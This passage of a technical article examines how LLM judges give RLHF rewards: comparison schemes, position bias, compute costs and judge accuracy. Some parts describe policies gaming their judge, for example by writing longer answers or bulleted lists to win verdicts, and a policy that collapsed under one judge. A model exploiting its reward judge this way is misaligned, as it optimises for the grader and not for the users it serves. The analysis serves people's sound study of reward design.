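where $q_i$ is the quality of response $i$, $c$ is the strength of the contrast with its opponent, and $e$ is a random error, independent each time. With all pairs, every response meets all the others, so the contrast term is nearly the same for everyone. It slightly widens the true gaps and never reverses them. Only the random error remains, and averaging 15 scores instead of two makes it smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{7.5}$, or about 2.7. For a group of 16, then, 7.5 times as many calls reduce the random error to a bit more than a third and remove the effect of the neighbours.

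NVIDIA considered 120 calls per prompt prohibitively expensive. *Nemotron 3 Nano* adds that the circle still connects all the responses. A chain of comparisons does lead from any response to any other, but a plain average doesn't use it. A method that worked with differences could. In the example, A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1 and C leads D by 3, which together imply that A leads D by 5, but the direct comparison gives a lead of only 3. Spreading this discrepancy evenly over the four comparisons leaves A ahead of B by 0.5, B ahead of C by 0.5 and C ahead of D by 2.5. This restores the judge's own order without another call. However, errors add up along the chain. For two responses on opposite sides of a circle of 16, the random error in their difference would be almost three times as large as with the plain average.

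Nemotron-Cascade 2 kept the aggregation rule and group size of Nemotron 3 Nano but had the judge compare every pair, in order to get high-quality training signals. Its RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps of 128 prompts, so comparing every pair took roughly 461,000 judge calls in total instead of 61,000.

The finished model scores 83.5 on Arena-Hard v2, while Nemotron 3 Nano, which was trained from the same pretrained model, scores 67.7. This gain cannot be attributed to the comparison scheme, because the paper contains no run in which only that scheme changes. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also describes a stage before RLHF in which the model learns from its own best earlier checkpoints. In a separate test, that method alone raised the score on the benchmark's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5.

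### Tournaments

A tournament instead eliminates responses that lose, so the judge compares the strongest ones most often. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to writing long research reports, which are especially hard to judge. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with tools for searching the web and reading pages, wrote eight reports per prompt. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, and it used five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written in advance for each prompt.

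In the simplest version, the software shuffles the eight reports and forms four pairs. The judge names the better report in each pair, and every winner gets a point and advances. Two more rounds leave a single winner, after 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls to the judge. The winner has three points, the runner-up two, the two second-round losers one each, and the other four reports zero.

One tournament ranks the middle of the group poorly. Take the four responses from the example above. If the draw pairs A with B and C with D, then A ends with two points and C with one, while B gets zero, the same as D. B was merely unlucky to meet A in the first round. The method therefore holds $M$ tournaments with a new shuffle each time, adds up each report's points $s_i$, and rescales the totals:

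$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group, so the best report receives a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. Every report in the correct format gets one more point. Over the three possible draws in the four-response example, A averages 2 points, B 0.67, C 0.33 and D 0, which matches the judge's order.

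Yang and colleagues compared tournaments with judging every pair of reports, where the reward was each report's share of wins, and with five pointwise methods. They scored the trained policies on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports on which the policy scored 32.13 before training. The hours are from the comparison after the first epoch (the first pass through the training data).

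| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score after epoch 1 | Score after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11.48 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

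The paper's main efficiency claim is based on the run with three tournaments. After the first epoch, that run scored 6.03 points higher than the all-pairs run, with a quarter fewer judge calls and in 23.5% less time. After the second epoch, its score fell to 47.81, 2.76 points below the all-pairs run.

Yang and colleagues attribute such reversals to the stage of training. They argue that sharp elimination works well early on, when the reports differ greatly in quality, and that a softer comparison is better later, when the reports are closer in quality. But this does not explain why three tournaments did worse in the second epoch than both two and four. Adding tournaments only averages out more of the randomness in the draw, so it should not make the reward worse. Variation between training runs is a simpler explanation for differences of this size, and it would make the lead of 6.03 points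 unreliable too. The results look more orderly after longer training, with third-epoch scores rising with the number of tournaments, from 51.91 with one to 54.46 with four and 55.34 with eight.

A second version has the judge read four reports at once and pick two winners. A group of eight then needs only three calls per tournament, although each call is longer. With eight tournaments, or 24 calls, this version scored 55.09 after the second epoch, the highest result at that point. The abstract gives its lead over the strongest baseline as 4.52 points, which is the lead over all pairs. GDPO, a pointwise method, scored slightly higher than all pairs after that epoch, at 50.71, and the lead over it is 4.38 points.

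The experiment has two other limitations. First, the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the benchmark, so a policy that had learned what this judge scores highly would do well whether or not people liked its reports. The paper reports that the method also worked with other policies and judges. Second, the number of judge calls doesn't reliably predict training time. Running four tournaments took exactly as many calls as comparing all pairs, but 15 hours less. The pointwise methods made one more call than a single tournament, but finished in a fifth of the time. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as the length of the reports.

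### Comparing every response with a fixed reference

The judge can also compare every response with the same fixed answer to the prompt. For N responses, this takes N calls, as many as comparing neighbours in a circle, but a response's reward doesn't depend on which responses are next to it.

Reflection, which develops open-weight models, used this scheme for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the prompts were public questions that ask for general knowledge or advice. The judge read only the policy's final answer and the reference. It compared them on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and returned one of five levels from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored", which Reflection mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1.

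The choice of reference determines how much the policy can learn. The table shows invented rewards for the four responses from the earlier example when each is compared with three different references. The five levels are evenly spaced.

| Response | Weak reference | Reference about as good as C | Strong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
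| D | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Against the weak reference, A, B and C all get the top level, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Against the strong reference, B and C still get the same level as each other. The judge never compares B and C directly, so it can separate them only by giving them different levels.

Reflection ran into the first of these problems. When the references were too easy, rewards were already at the top of the scale when training began. References from mid-sized models worked at first, but by the end the policy had become too strong for them. A reference that suits the policy at the start may therefore not suit it later. A circle avoids this problem because the opponents improve along with the policy.

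Reflection also checked its references for accuracy. It had several models answer each prompt, went through the answers in a fixed order of priority, and kept the first one that passed checks for factual accuracy and being up to date. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no answer passed. The policy did better on Reflection's internal comparison test after the team switched to stronger references and a stronger judge, but the team changed both at once, so the contribution of each is unknown.

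Unlike the other schemes, a fixed reference makes the average reward a measure of progress. If a policy wins 40% of its comparisons with the reference one week and 60% the next, it has improved by the judge's standards. When responses compete only with each other, the average win rate is always one half, however good the policy becomes. Yang and colleagues therefore used the external benchmark rather than their tournament rewards to decide whether training had converged.

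The model of the judge's scores from above also allows a comparison with the circle. A fixed reference eliminates the contrast with neighbours but gives each response only one score, so its random error is not averaged. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the random error and $\sigma_q$ that of quality within the group, the squared error of a reward is

$$\text{circular: } \frac{\sigma_e^2 + c^2\sigma_q^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{fixed reference: } \sigma_e^2$$

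The fixed reference is better when a response's neighbours affect its score more than the judge's own randomness does, which happens when $c\,\sigma_q$ is larger than $\sigma_e$. With $\sigma_q = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.5$, a contrast of $c = 0.3$ gives a typical error of 0.41 for the circle and 0.50 for the fixed reference. At $c = 0.6$ the circle's error rises to 0.55. A developer could measure $c$ by having the judge score the same response many times beside a weak opponent and many times beside a strong one.

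*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a version of the 120-billion-parameter Super model that NVIDIA trained mainly with RLHF and from which the final model later learned. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had compared the policy's responses with each other in a circle, but for this teacher it compared all of them with an answer from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model from Google. NVIDIA also replaced the judge's overall score with the mean of separate scores for each criterion in a rubric. The paper gives no reason for either change.

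The second change may make the first work better. An overall score from 1 to 5 can take only five values, so a group of 16 responses must contain many ties. The mean of four such scores can take 17 values, and two responses that both beat the reference can still receive different rewards.

Results for the finished model do not show whether the new scheme is better. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, Nemotron 3.5 Super wins 52.7% of comparisons and the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra wins 34.3%. In style-corrected human votes on Text Arena, the two score about the same, at 1420 ± 12 and 1426 ± 7, although Super's score is preliminary. NVIDIA also changed the judge, added preference data and updated other parts of the training, so even a clear difference could not be attributed to the reference alone.

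The same paper combines a circle with common opponents in a scheme that NVIDIA uses to select the best of several finished attempts at a task, not to train the policy. The judge first compares five attempts around a random circle. The two with the best results become "pivots", and the judge compares them with each other and with each of the remaining attempts. This gives an attempt that had strong neighbours in the circle a second chance, against opponents that all the others also face. With five candidates, the scheme covers eight or nine of the ten possible pairs, so it saves almost no judge calls. With 16, it would cover 41 or 42 of the 120. As a training reward, it would give a finer order than the circle alone but need about two and a half times as many calls. It also concentrates on comparisons with the best responses, while GRPO learns from the worst as well.

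### How much of a verdict the reward should keep

The reward can use the judge's scores, how strongly it prefers one response, the probabilities it assigns to the words of its verdict, or only its ranking of the responses.

Reflection compared three of these forms for Beam, and the five-level verdicts on pairs worked best. Pointwise scores bunched together, covering only about a quarter of the reward range within a group. The third form used preference logits, the raw numbers from which the judge computes the probability of each verdict. These saturated during training, and responses barely better than the reference, or no better, received almost the maximum reward.

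If a group's scores bunch into a quarter of the range, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would spread them back out, but it would magnify the judge's errors too. If the real differences shrink to a quarter of their size and the random errors don't shrink, the errors become four times as large relative to the differences. Bunching also produces ties, because a quarter of a ten-point scale leaves about three different scores for the whole group.

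The logits probably saturate because the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict. Once it has written that the first answer is slightly clearer, it is almost certain to name that answer as the winner. The probability of the verdict then measures how well it follows from the reasoning, not how much better the answer is. A five-level verdict avoids this because the judge has to state the size of the difference in words.

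Probabilities can still be useful if the judge grades on a finer scale. In NVIDIA's selection method, the judge grades each attempt on a 20-step scale, and the score is the average of the grades weighted by their probabilities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the difference between two scores into a preference. The scores differ by at most 1, so the preference stays between 0.27 and 0.73 and cannot saturate.

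At the other extreme, a developer can keep only which response won each comparison. In their all-pairs runs, Yang and colleagues set each response's reward to the share of its comparisons that it wins. In the example with four responses, A, B, C and D get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Averaging the scores from the same six verdicts gave 4.83, 4.17, 3.67 and 1.67.

| Response | Advantage from averaged scores | Advantage from share of wins |
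|---|---|---|
| A | +1.06 | +1.34 |
| B | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| C | +0.07 | −0.45 |
| D | −1.62 | −1.34 |

C's advantage changes sign when ranks replace scores. C scores slightly above the group average because D's very low score pulls the average down. But C ranks in the lower half of the group, so the optimizer would make it less probable if it used ranks.

A ranking does not depend on how the judge uses its scale. A judge that gives only 4s and 5s can still order the responses, and a policy cannot push the whole group to the top of the scale. But ranks do not show how much the responses differ. If the judge's verdicts were consistent, four letters of near-identical quality would receive the same rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 as a group with one excellent and one useless letter. Any accidental preference of the judge would then count as much as a real difference. Omitting the division by the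 standard deviation protects averaged scores from this problem but does not help here, because the ranks already have the same spread in every group. Rescaling each group to run from 0 to 1, as *Tournament-GRPO* does, has a similar effect.

### Position bias

Judges often favour a response for its position in the prompt rather than its content, some preferring the first response and others the second. Training a judge on every pair in both orders, as NVIDIA does, reduces this position bias but may not eliminate it. The comparison scheme determines how much of the remaining bias reaches the policy.

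Suppose that coming first adds $b$ to a response's score and coming second subtracts $b$. In a circle each response comes first in one comparison and second in the other, so its average contains $+b$ and $-b$ and the bias cancels. A careless implementation of all pairs is much worse. If the software lists the responses from 1 to N and always puts the lower number first, response $i$ comes first N − $i$ times and second $i$ − 1 times, and its average reward contains a bias of

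$$b\,\frac{N + 1 - 2i}{N - 1}$$

Response 1 receives the full $+b$ and response N the full $-b$, whatever their quality. A balanced schedule reduces this bias without adding comparisons. For 16 responses, it puts each one first in seven or eight of its 15 comparisons, which leaves only a fifteenth of the bias. Tournaments shuffle the responses before each round, which turns the bias into random noise that averages out over repeated tournaments.

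With a fixed reference, Reflection fixed the order for each prompt. For a given prompt, the policy's answer comes first in every comparison of the group or second in every comparison. If coming first adds $b$ to each response, it also adds $b$ to the group's mean, and the subtraction removes it:

$$(q_i + b) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(q_j + b) = q_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_j$$

The standard deviation does not change either. Drawing the order at random for each response would be worse. For example, suppose four responses have true rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, and the bias is 0.1. If the first and third come before the reference and the others after it, the rewards become 0.85, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.15. The two middle responses are equally good, but GRPO would reinforce the third and discourage the second.

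The bias cancels only if it is the same for every response in the group, and it may differ for several reasons. The simplest is that the scale has a minimum and a maximum. If the bias raises each verdict by one level, true rewards of 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 become 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.50. The best response is already at the maximum, so it loses its lead over the second.

A bias may also matter more in close comparisons than in clear ones. Suppose the chance of beating the reference follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and appearing first adds one point to a response's quality while appearing second subtracts one. The table shows the reward minus the group's mean for four responses.

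| Lead over the reference | No bias | Policy always first | Policy always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.33 |
| +1 | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| −1 | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.29 |

The responses stay in the same order, because a better response still has a better chance at the same position, but the distances between them change. The best response gets 0.19 on a prompt where the policy's response comes first and 0.33 on one where it comes second. Putting the policy's response first on half of the prompts balances this difference over the whole run, but not within a group.

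Position bias can change the ranking of responses within a group if the bias depends on what they contain. For example, a judge might favour the first position only when both answers are long. Long responses in the group would then receive a bonus that could lift one above a better short response. Fixing the order in which the judge sees the answers does not prevent this. The policy might gradually learn to write longer responses on prompts where its answer comes first, if it could identify them, or on all prompts if the effect did not balance out.

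Beam's own recipe contains another exception, because multiplying a reward that has a constant bias makes the bias vary between responses. To stop the policy from gaming the judge, Reflection added two graders that check for faults such as unnecessary follow-up questions, and multiplied the preference reward by their penalty factors. Suppose two responses both deserve a preference reward of 0.50, and one has a penalty factor of 0.8. Without bias, their final rewards are 0.50 and 0.40, a gap of 0.10. With a bias of +0.2 they are 0.70 and 0.56, a gap of 0.14, and with a bias of −0.2 they are 0.30 and 0.24, a gap of 0.06. The same fault therefore lowers the reward by more than twice as much on prompts where the judge is biased towards the policy's position as on prompts where it is biased against it. Subtracting a penalty instead, as Reflection did for long answers, avoids this.

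The more thorough protection is to have the judge read every pair in both orders and average the results. This treats all prompts alike even when the bias depends on how close the comparison is. NVIDIA does this when it selects among finished attempts and when it runs its chat benchmark of 3,713 prompts. In training, it would double the judge calls needed to compare each response with a fixed reference, from 2,048 to 4,096 for a step with 128 prompts and 16 responses per prompt.

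## What one training step costs

Increasing judge calls from 2,048 to 4,096 may barely change the compute a training step needs or may nearly double it, depending on the judge's size, the length of its input and output per call, and how much compute the rest of the step uses. Counting arithmetic operations gives a first estimate.

### Counting operations

To process one token, a language model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. That takes two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per active parameter, whether the model reads the token or writes it. Training on a token takes about six: two to process the token as usual, two to work backwards through the network calculating how the loss depends on each layer's input, and two to calculate how the loss depends on each parameter.

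A judge only reads and writes, so its cost is

$$F_{\text{judge}} = 2\, C\, (T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{written}})\, P_{\text{judge}}$$

where $C$ is the number of judge calls, $T_{\text{read}}$ and $T_{\text{written}}$ are the tokens per call, and $P_{\text{judge}}$ is the number of active parameters. The policy writes each rollout and then trains on it. For $n$ rollouts of $L$ tokens each, that costs

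$$F_{\text{policy}} = (2 + 6)\, n\, L\, P_{\text{policy}}$$

Both formulas leave out attention, the operation that lets each token use information from earlier ones, so their estimates are somewhat low. This matters most for very long rollouts, because attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer.

### A step of Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)*, part of the training documentation for Nemotron 3 Super, lists 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or 2,048 rollouts. The policy has 12 billion active parameters and the judge has 22 billion. The documentation gives a maximum sequence length of 49,152 tokens but no averages, so this example assumes that a rollout has 5,000 tokens, including a 1,000-token final answer. It also assumes that the judge reads 2,500 tokens per call (two final answers plus 500 tokens of instructions and conversation) and writes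 2,000.

| Part of the step | Calculation | FLOPs, in units of 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the rollouts | 2 × 2,048 × 5,000 × 12 billion | 2.5 |
| Training the policy | 6 × 2,048 × 5,000 × 12 billion | 7.4 |
| Judging in a circle | 2 × 2,048 × 4,500 × 22 billion | 4.1 |
| Judging all pairs | 2 × 15,360 × 4,500 × 22 billion | 30.4 |

The judge accounts for 29% of the step's FLOPs with circular comparison. Comparing all pairs raises that share to 76%, and the whole step then uses 2.9 times as many FLOPs.

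NVIDIA applies a KL penalty in this stage, which adds another 2.5 units for the reference model and lowers the judge's share to 25% or 71%.

Dividing one formula by the other shows what drives the judge's share. If the judge makes $k$ calls per rollout, then

$$\frac{F_{\text{judge}}}{F_{\text{policy}}} = k \cdot \frac{(T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{written}})\, P_{\text{judge}}}{4\, L\, P_{\text{policy}}}$$

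In the example, this is 0.41 for a circle ($k = 1$) and 3.1 for all pairs ($k = 7.5$). The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the reference model.

| Change to the example | Judge's share, circular | Judge's share, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 76% |
| Rollouts of 20,000 tokens, with final answers as before | 9% | 44% |
| Judge writes 8,000 tokens per call | 49% | 88% |
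| Judge also reads both reasoning traces | 53% | 90% |
| Judge with 3 billion active parameters | 5% | 30% |
| Judge with 55 billion active parameters | 51% | 89% |

A judge could plausibly write 8,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues let the policy write up to 15,000 tokens and the judge up to 20,000 in their experiments.

The policy's size matters as much as the judge's. In the all-pairs run of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the policy has only about 3 billion active parameters and the judge has 22 billion. At the lengths assumed here, judging would take 93% of the FLOPs in such a step, and still 62% if the responses were compared in a circle instead of in all pairs.

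### Why the time differs from the FLOPs

A FLOP usually takes longer when a model is writing than when it is reading. When a model reads a text, the accelerator fetches each parameter from memory and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. When a model writes, the accelerator has to fetch the parameters again for every token, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory.

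An NVIDIA H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but fetch only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. Each 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the chip must use each parameter it fetches for about 300 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. A single 2,500-token judge prompt is enough, because the chip can process the prompt's tokens together. Writing judgments is efficient only if the chip works on about 300 of them at once, because each adds only one token at a time.

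A mixture-of-experts judge needs still more simultaneous judgments because each token uses only some of its parameters. In the Qwen-based judge, that share is about a tenth, so using every parameter 300 times takes roughly ten times as many judgments. Each judgment also needs its own cache of intermediate results for the tokens already processed, and the memory these caches take up limits how many judgments fit on a chip. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) likewise notes that memory bandwidth typically limits how fast a model writes and that large batches help. With very large batches, communication between chips may become the bottleneck. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, a mixture-of-experts model that runs across many accelerators at high throughput spends most of its time sending tokens to the chips that hold the right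 experts.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs. Writing 128 responses of 512 tokens takes 30 to 45 seconds. Training on them four times over takes 8 to 12 seconds, although by the count above it needs twelve times as many FLOPs as writing them. Scoring them with a scalar reward model, which only reads the responses, takes 5 to 8 seconds.

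Actual runs show the same pattern, though not always. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two reasoning models with automatically checkable rewards. Sampling should account for at most a quarter of the FLOPs in such a step, but in the main reinforcement learning stage it took 81% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. This was partly because of memory bandwidth and partly because a few long rollouts held up the rest of the batch. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384. In an earlier stage that used much less compute, sampling took only 37% and 23% of the time, respectively. For RLHF in general, *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that sampling's share is above 68%.

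A judge that reasons at length has the same problems. In the Nemotron example, reading makes up more than half of the judge's FLOPs but probably much less than half of its time. In the extreme case where only writing took time, and that time was proportional to tokens times active parameters, the judge would account for 42% of the time with a circle and 85% with all pairs, compared with 29% and 76% of the FLOPs.

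### Measured costs

A reward that needs no model takes almost no time to compute. In the early stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing the rewards for 150 steps took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds. Reward models take longer, and judges take longer still. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* finds that generative reward models can take about five times as long as scalar ones in relatively controlled comparisons.

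Scoring is only part of a training run, so the effect on the whole run is smaller. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) timed complete runs with different rewards on the same hardware. The models had about 8 billion parameters, and the policy wrote eight responses per prompt. The call counts below follow from those eight responses and the paper's eight reference answers per prompt.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours |
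|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | none | 8.2 |
| Judge, one reference answer | 8 | 10.5 |
| Judge, all pairs | 28 | 13.2 |
| Judge, eight reference answers | 64 | 10.6 |
| Judge, all pairs, eight votes per pair | 224 | 15.2 |
| Judge, eight reference answers, eight votes per pair | 512 | 11.8 |

Going from 8 judge calls to 224 lengthened training by 45%. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel while the policy was updating, so much of the judging added no time to training. The additional calls may also have filled batches that were too small to use the chips fully. Multiplying the time of one call by the number of calls will therefore give much too high an estimate for a set-up like this one.

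In the table, the run with eight reference answers finished 2.6 hours sooner than the run comparing all pairs, even though it required more than twice as many calls. The paper attributes the advantage to needing fewer comparisons, but with eight responses, references require fewer comparisons than all pairs only when there are three or fewer of them. The run may have finished sooner because the judge can compare a response with a reference as soon as the response is finished, whereas a comparison between two responses has to wait for the slower one.

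On a much smaller scale, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, compared a judge with a substitute that needs much less compute. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about Thai law and cite the relevant sections. Rules scored the citations. For answer quality, one version of the reward used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge whether a response covered the reference answer and whether it contradicted it. The other used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to measure how similar the response was to the reference answer.

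Training took 264 GPU-hours with the judge and 104 with the embedding score, or about $216 and $85 at the rental prices of the time. Most of the difference comes from the second GPU reserved for the judge, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute it to the judge's slowness. The run with the judge took 132 hours on two GPUs, only 27% longer than the 104 hours the embedding run took on one. If the policy's own work took 104 hours in both runs and stopped whenever the judge was working, the judge was busy for only 28 of the 132 hours. Running both models on one GPU would have avoided much of that idle time, if both had fit in its memory.

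The embedding score worked well on questions like those in the training data. On a test of general commercial law, all three trained models did better overall with it than with the judge. On a harder set of tax rulings, two of the three did better with the judge, and similarity to the reference answer hardly correlated with response quality. An embedding score also needs a reference answer that is close to the only right one, and open-ended requests have no such answer.

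The compute ratio of 2.5 comes from one small set-up. The policy wrote ten responses per question and trained only a small set of added parameters. The judge was compressed to four bits per parameter, read one response at a time, and was not a reasoning model. A large judge that writes thousands of tokens about every pair could use far more compute relative to its policy.

### Making each judge call cheaper

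The most direct way to speed up judging is to make the judge write less, since writing is the slow part. For the alignment teacher of Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained a new variant of its Nemotron 3 Ultra judge with a penalty on the length of its reasoning. Such a penalty lowers the judge's reward according to the number of tokens in its assessment, so the shorter of two equally accurate assessments gets the higher advantage. If the penalty is too strong, the judge may learn to skip necessary checks.

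Keeping the Ultra judge's output short made sense. With 55 billion active parameters, the judge would use about half of the FLOPs in the worked example even with one call per rollout. Cutting its output from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 would reduce its FLOPs by only 22%, because it would still have to read 2,500 tokens. But the shorter output would halve the number of forward passes needed for writing, which take up most of the judging time.

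NVIDIA combined the shorter reasoning with multi-token prediction. A small additional part of the model drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Memory bandwidth limits generation speed, so checking several tokens takes little longer than producing one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* attributes "substantially faster training" to the two measures together but gives no figure for either.

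Measurements on NVIDIA's policies indicate how much multi-token prediction could speed up generation. With drafts of seven tokens, Nemotron 3 Super gains an average of 3.45 tokens per check. Nemotron 3.5 Super gains 4.61 when it samples at a temperature of 1, up from 3.79 before additional training of the drafting part. The gain also depends on the text, with 5.44 tokens for code and 3.87 for writing tasks. These numbers are upper limits on the speedup, since drafting takes time too. The method also requires more arithmetic, because the full model must process the tokens it rejects. It therefore helps most when batches are small and the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, though *Nemotron 3 Super* cites evidence of gains in larger batches too.

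NVIDIA measured the effect of similar techniques when it translated English documents into Indian languages with a 31-billion-parameter model. Drafting, 8-bit parameters and a faster implementation of attention together reduced the median compute from 0.835 to 0.335 GPU-hours per million input tokens, or by 60%. Storing parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes that the chip has to fetch for each pass. The reduction might be similar for a judge, since it too writes nearly as much as it reads, but NVIDIA did not test that.

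A smaller judge uses less compute for both reading and writing. In the worked example, a judge with 3 billion active parameters could compare all pairs with about the same FLOPs as the 22-billion judge uses for a circle. Whether 7.5 verdicts from the small judge are better than one from the large judge depends on how much less accurate the small judge is. In three of the four judge-policy pairs that Zhao and colleagues tested, the judge had fewer active parameters than the policy, for example 10 billion for a policy with 72 billion.

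The developer can also leave out the written reasoning. *RLBFF* (2025) trains a model to read a prompt, a response and a written principle. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, so the model needs to write at most one token. This makes it a scalar reward model, although it can apply whatever principle the developer supplies. At the lengths assumed above, it would read about 1,500 tokens per response and need a third of the FLOPs of a pairwise judge of the same size.

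Finally, all judge calls for a group begin with the same instructions and conversation, so the software can process that part once and reuse the cache. When several comparisons put the same answer first, it can reuse the cache for that answer too. The table applies this to one group of 16 in the worked example.

| Comparison scheme | Tokens read without reuse | Tokens read with reuse | Reduction in the judge's FLOPs |
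|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 40,000 | 32,500 | 10% |
| All pairs | 300,000 | 136,500 | 30% |
| Fixed reference, placed first | 40,000 | 17,500 | 31% |

Reuse doesn't reduce the number of tokens the judge writes, so it will usually save a smaller share of time than of reading. It works only if the shared text comes first in the judge's input and calls from the same group go to the same accelerators while the cache is still in memory. As with scoring several responses in one pass, the saving grows with the length of the shared text. If the judge had to read a 20,000-token conversation before each pair of answers, reuse would cut the reading for a circle of 16 from 352,000 tokens to 52,000.

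## What a more careful judge buys, and how policies exploit judges

NVIDIA penalized the length of its judge's reasoning to speed up training. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the longer reasoning would have added. This can be measured by the judge's accuracy on a benchmark (the share of labelled pairs on which its verdict matches the label) or by the quality of the policy trained on its rewards, and the two measures often disagree. Benchmark results are much more common because testing a judge takes far less compute than training a policy.

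### Accuracy on benchmarks and the policies that result

Long reasoning clearly improves a judge's accuracy. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not normally reason at length, to do so when judging. A larger reasoning model wrote ten assessments of each training pair, and they fine-tuned the judge on the longest one that reached the right verdict. Reinforcement learning on verdicts then cut the judge's output on RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800 with almost no loss of accuracy.

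| Reward model (all from the same 8B model) | Tokens written per pair | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | none | 68.3% |
| Short reasoning, one verdict | 102 | 67.8% |
| Short reasoning, majority of 16 verdicts | 1,535 | 68.1% |
| Long reasoning, one verdict | 1,799 | 75.1% |

The abstract reports a gain of 8%, but these figures show about 7 points. The last two judges write similar amounts of text, so one long assessment helped much more than 16 short ones.

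The policies benefited much less. Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts with either long-reasoning or short-reasoning judges and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed model. After correction for length, win rates were 31.6% to 31.9% with long-reasoning judges and 31.7% to 31.9% with short-reasoning judges. The uncorrected win rate was higher with long-reasoning judges, at up to 47.2% compared with 41.1%, but those policies also wrote longer answers.

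One explanation is that the prompts were too easy. On a test set from the same source as the training prompts, the long-reasoning judge was right on 65.0% of pairs and the short-reasoning judge on 64.4%. A judge's skill at finding the subtle errors in RM-Bench helps little if the policy's responses rarely differ by such errors.

Almost equally accurate judges can also produce very different policies. *R-Align* compared RRM-32B, a specialized judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general model not trained as a judge, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but in independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

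The two judges differed in how often they were right for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* calls the share of correct verdicts that rest on unsound reasons spurious correctness. In its example, a judge correctly prefers the kinder of two responses to an upset user, but because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write more lists instead of becoming more considerate. To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons agreed with it. Multiplying accuracy by the share of correct verdicts that are sound gives a stricter score:

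$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B judged 74.7% of pairs correctly, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts were spurious. Its fidelity, the share of all pairs with a correct and non-spurious verdict, was therefore 30.6%. Qwen3-14B judged 74.1% of pairs correctly, and 40.0% of those correct verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity was 44.5%.

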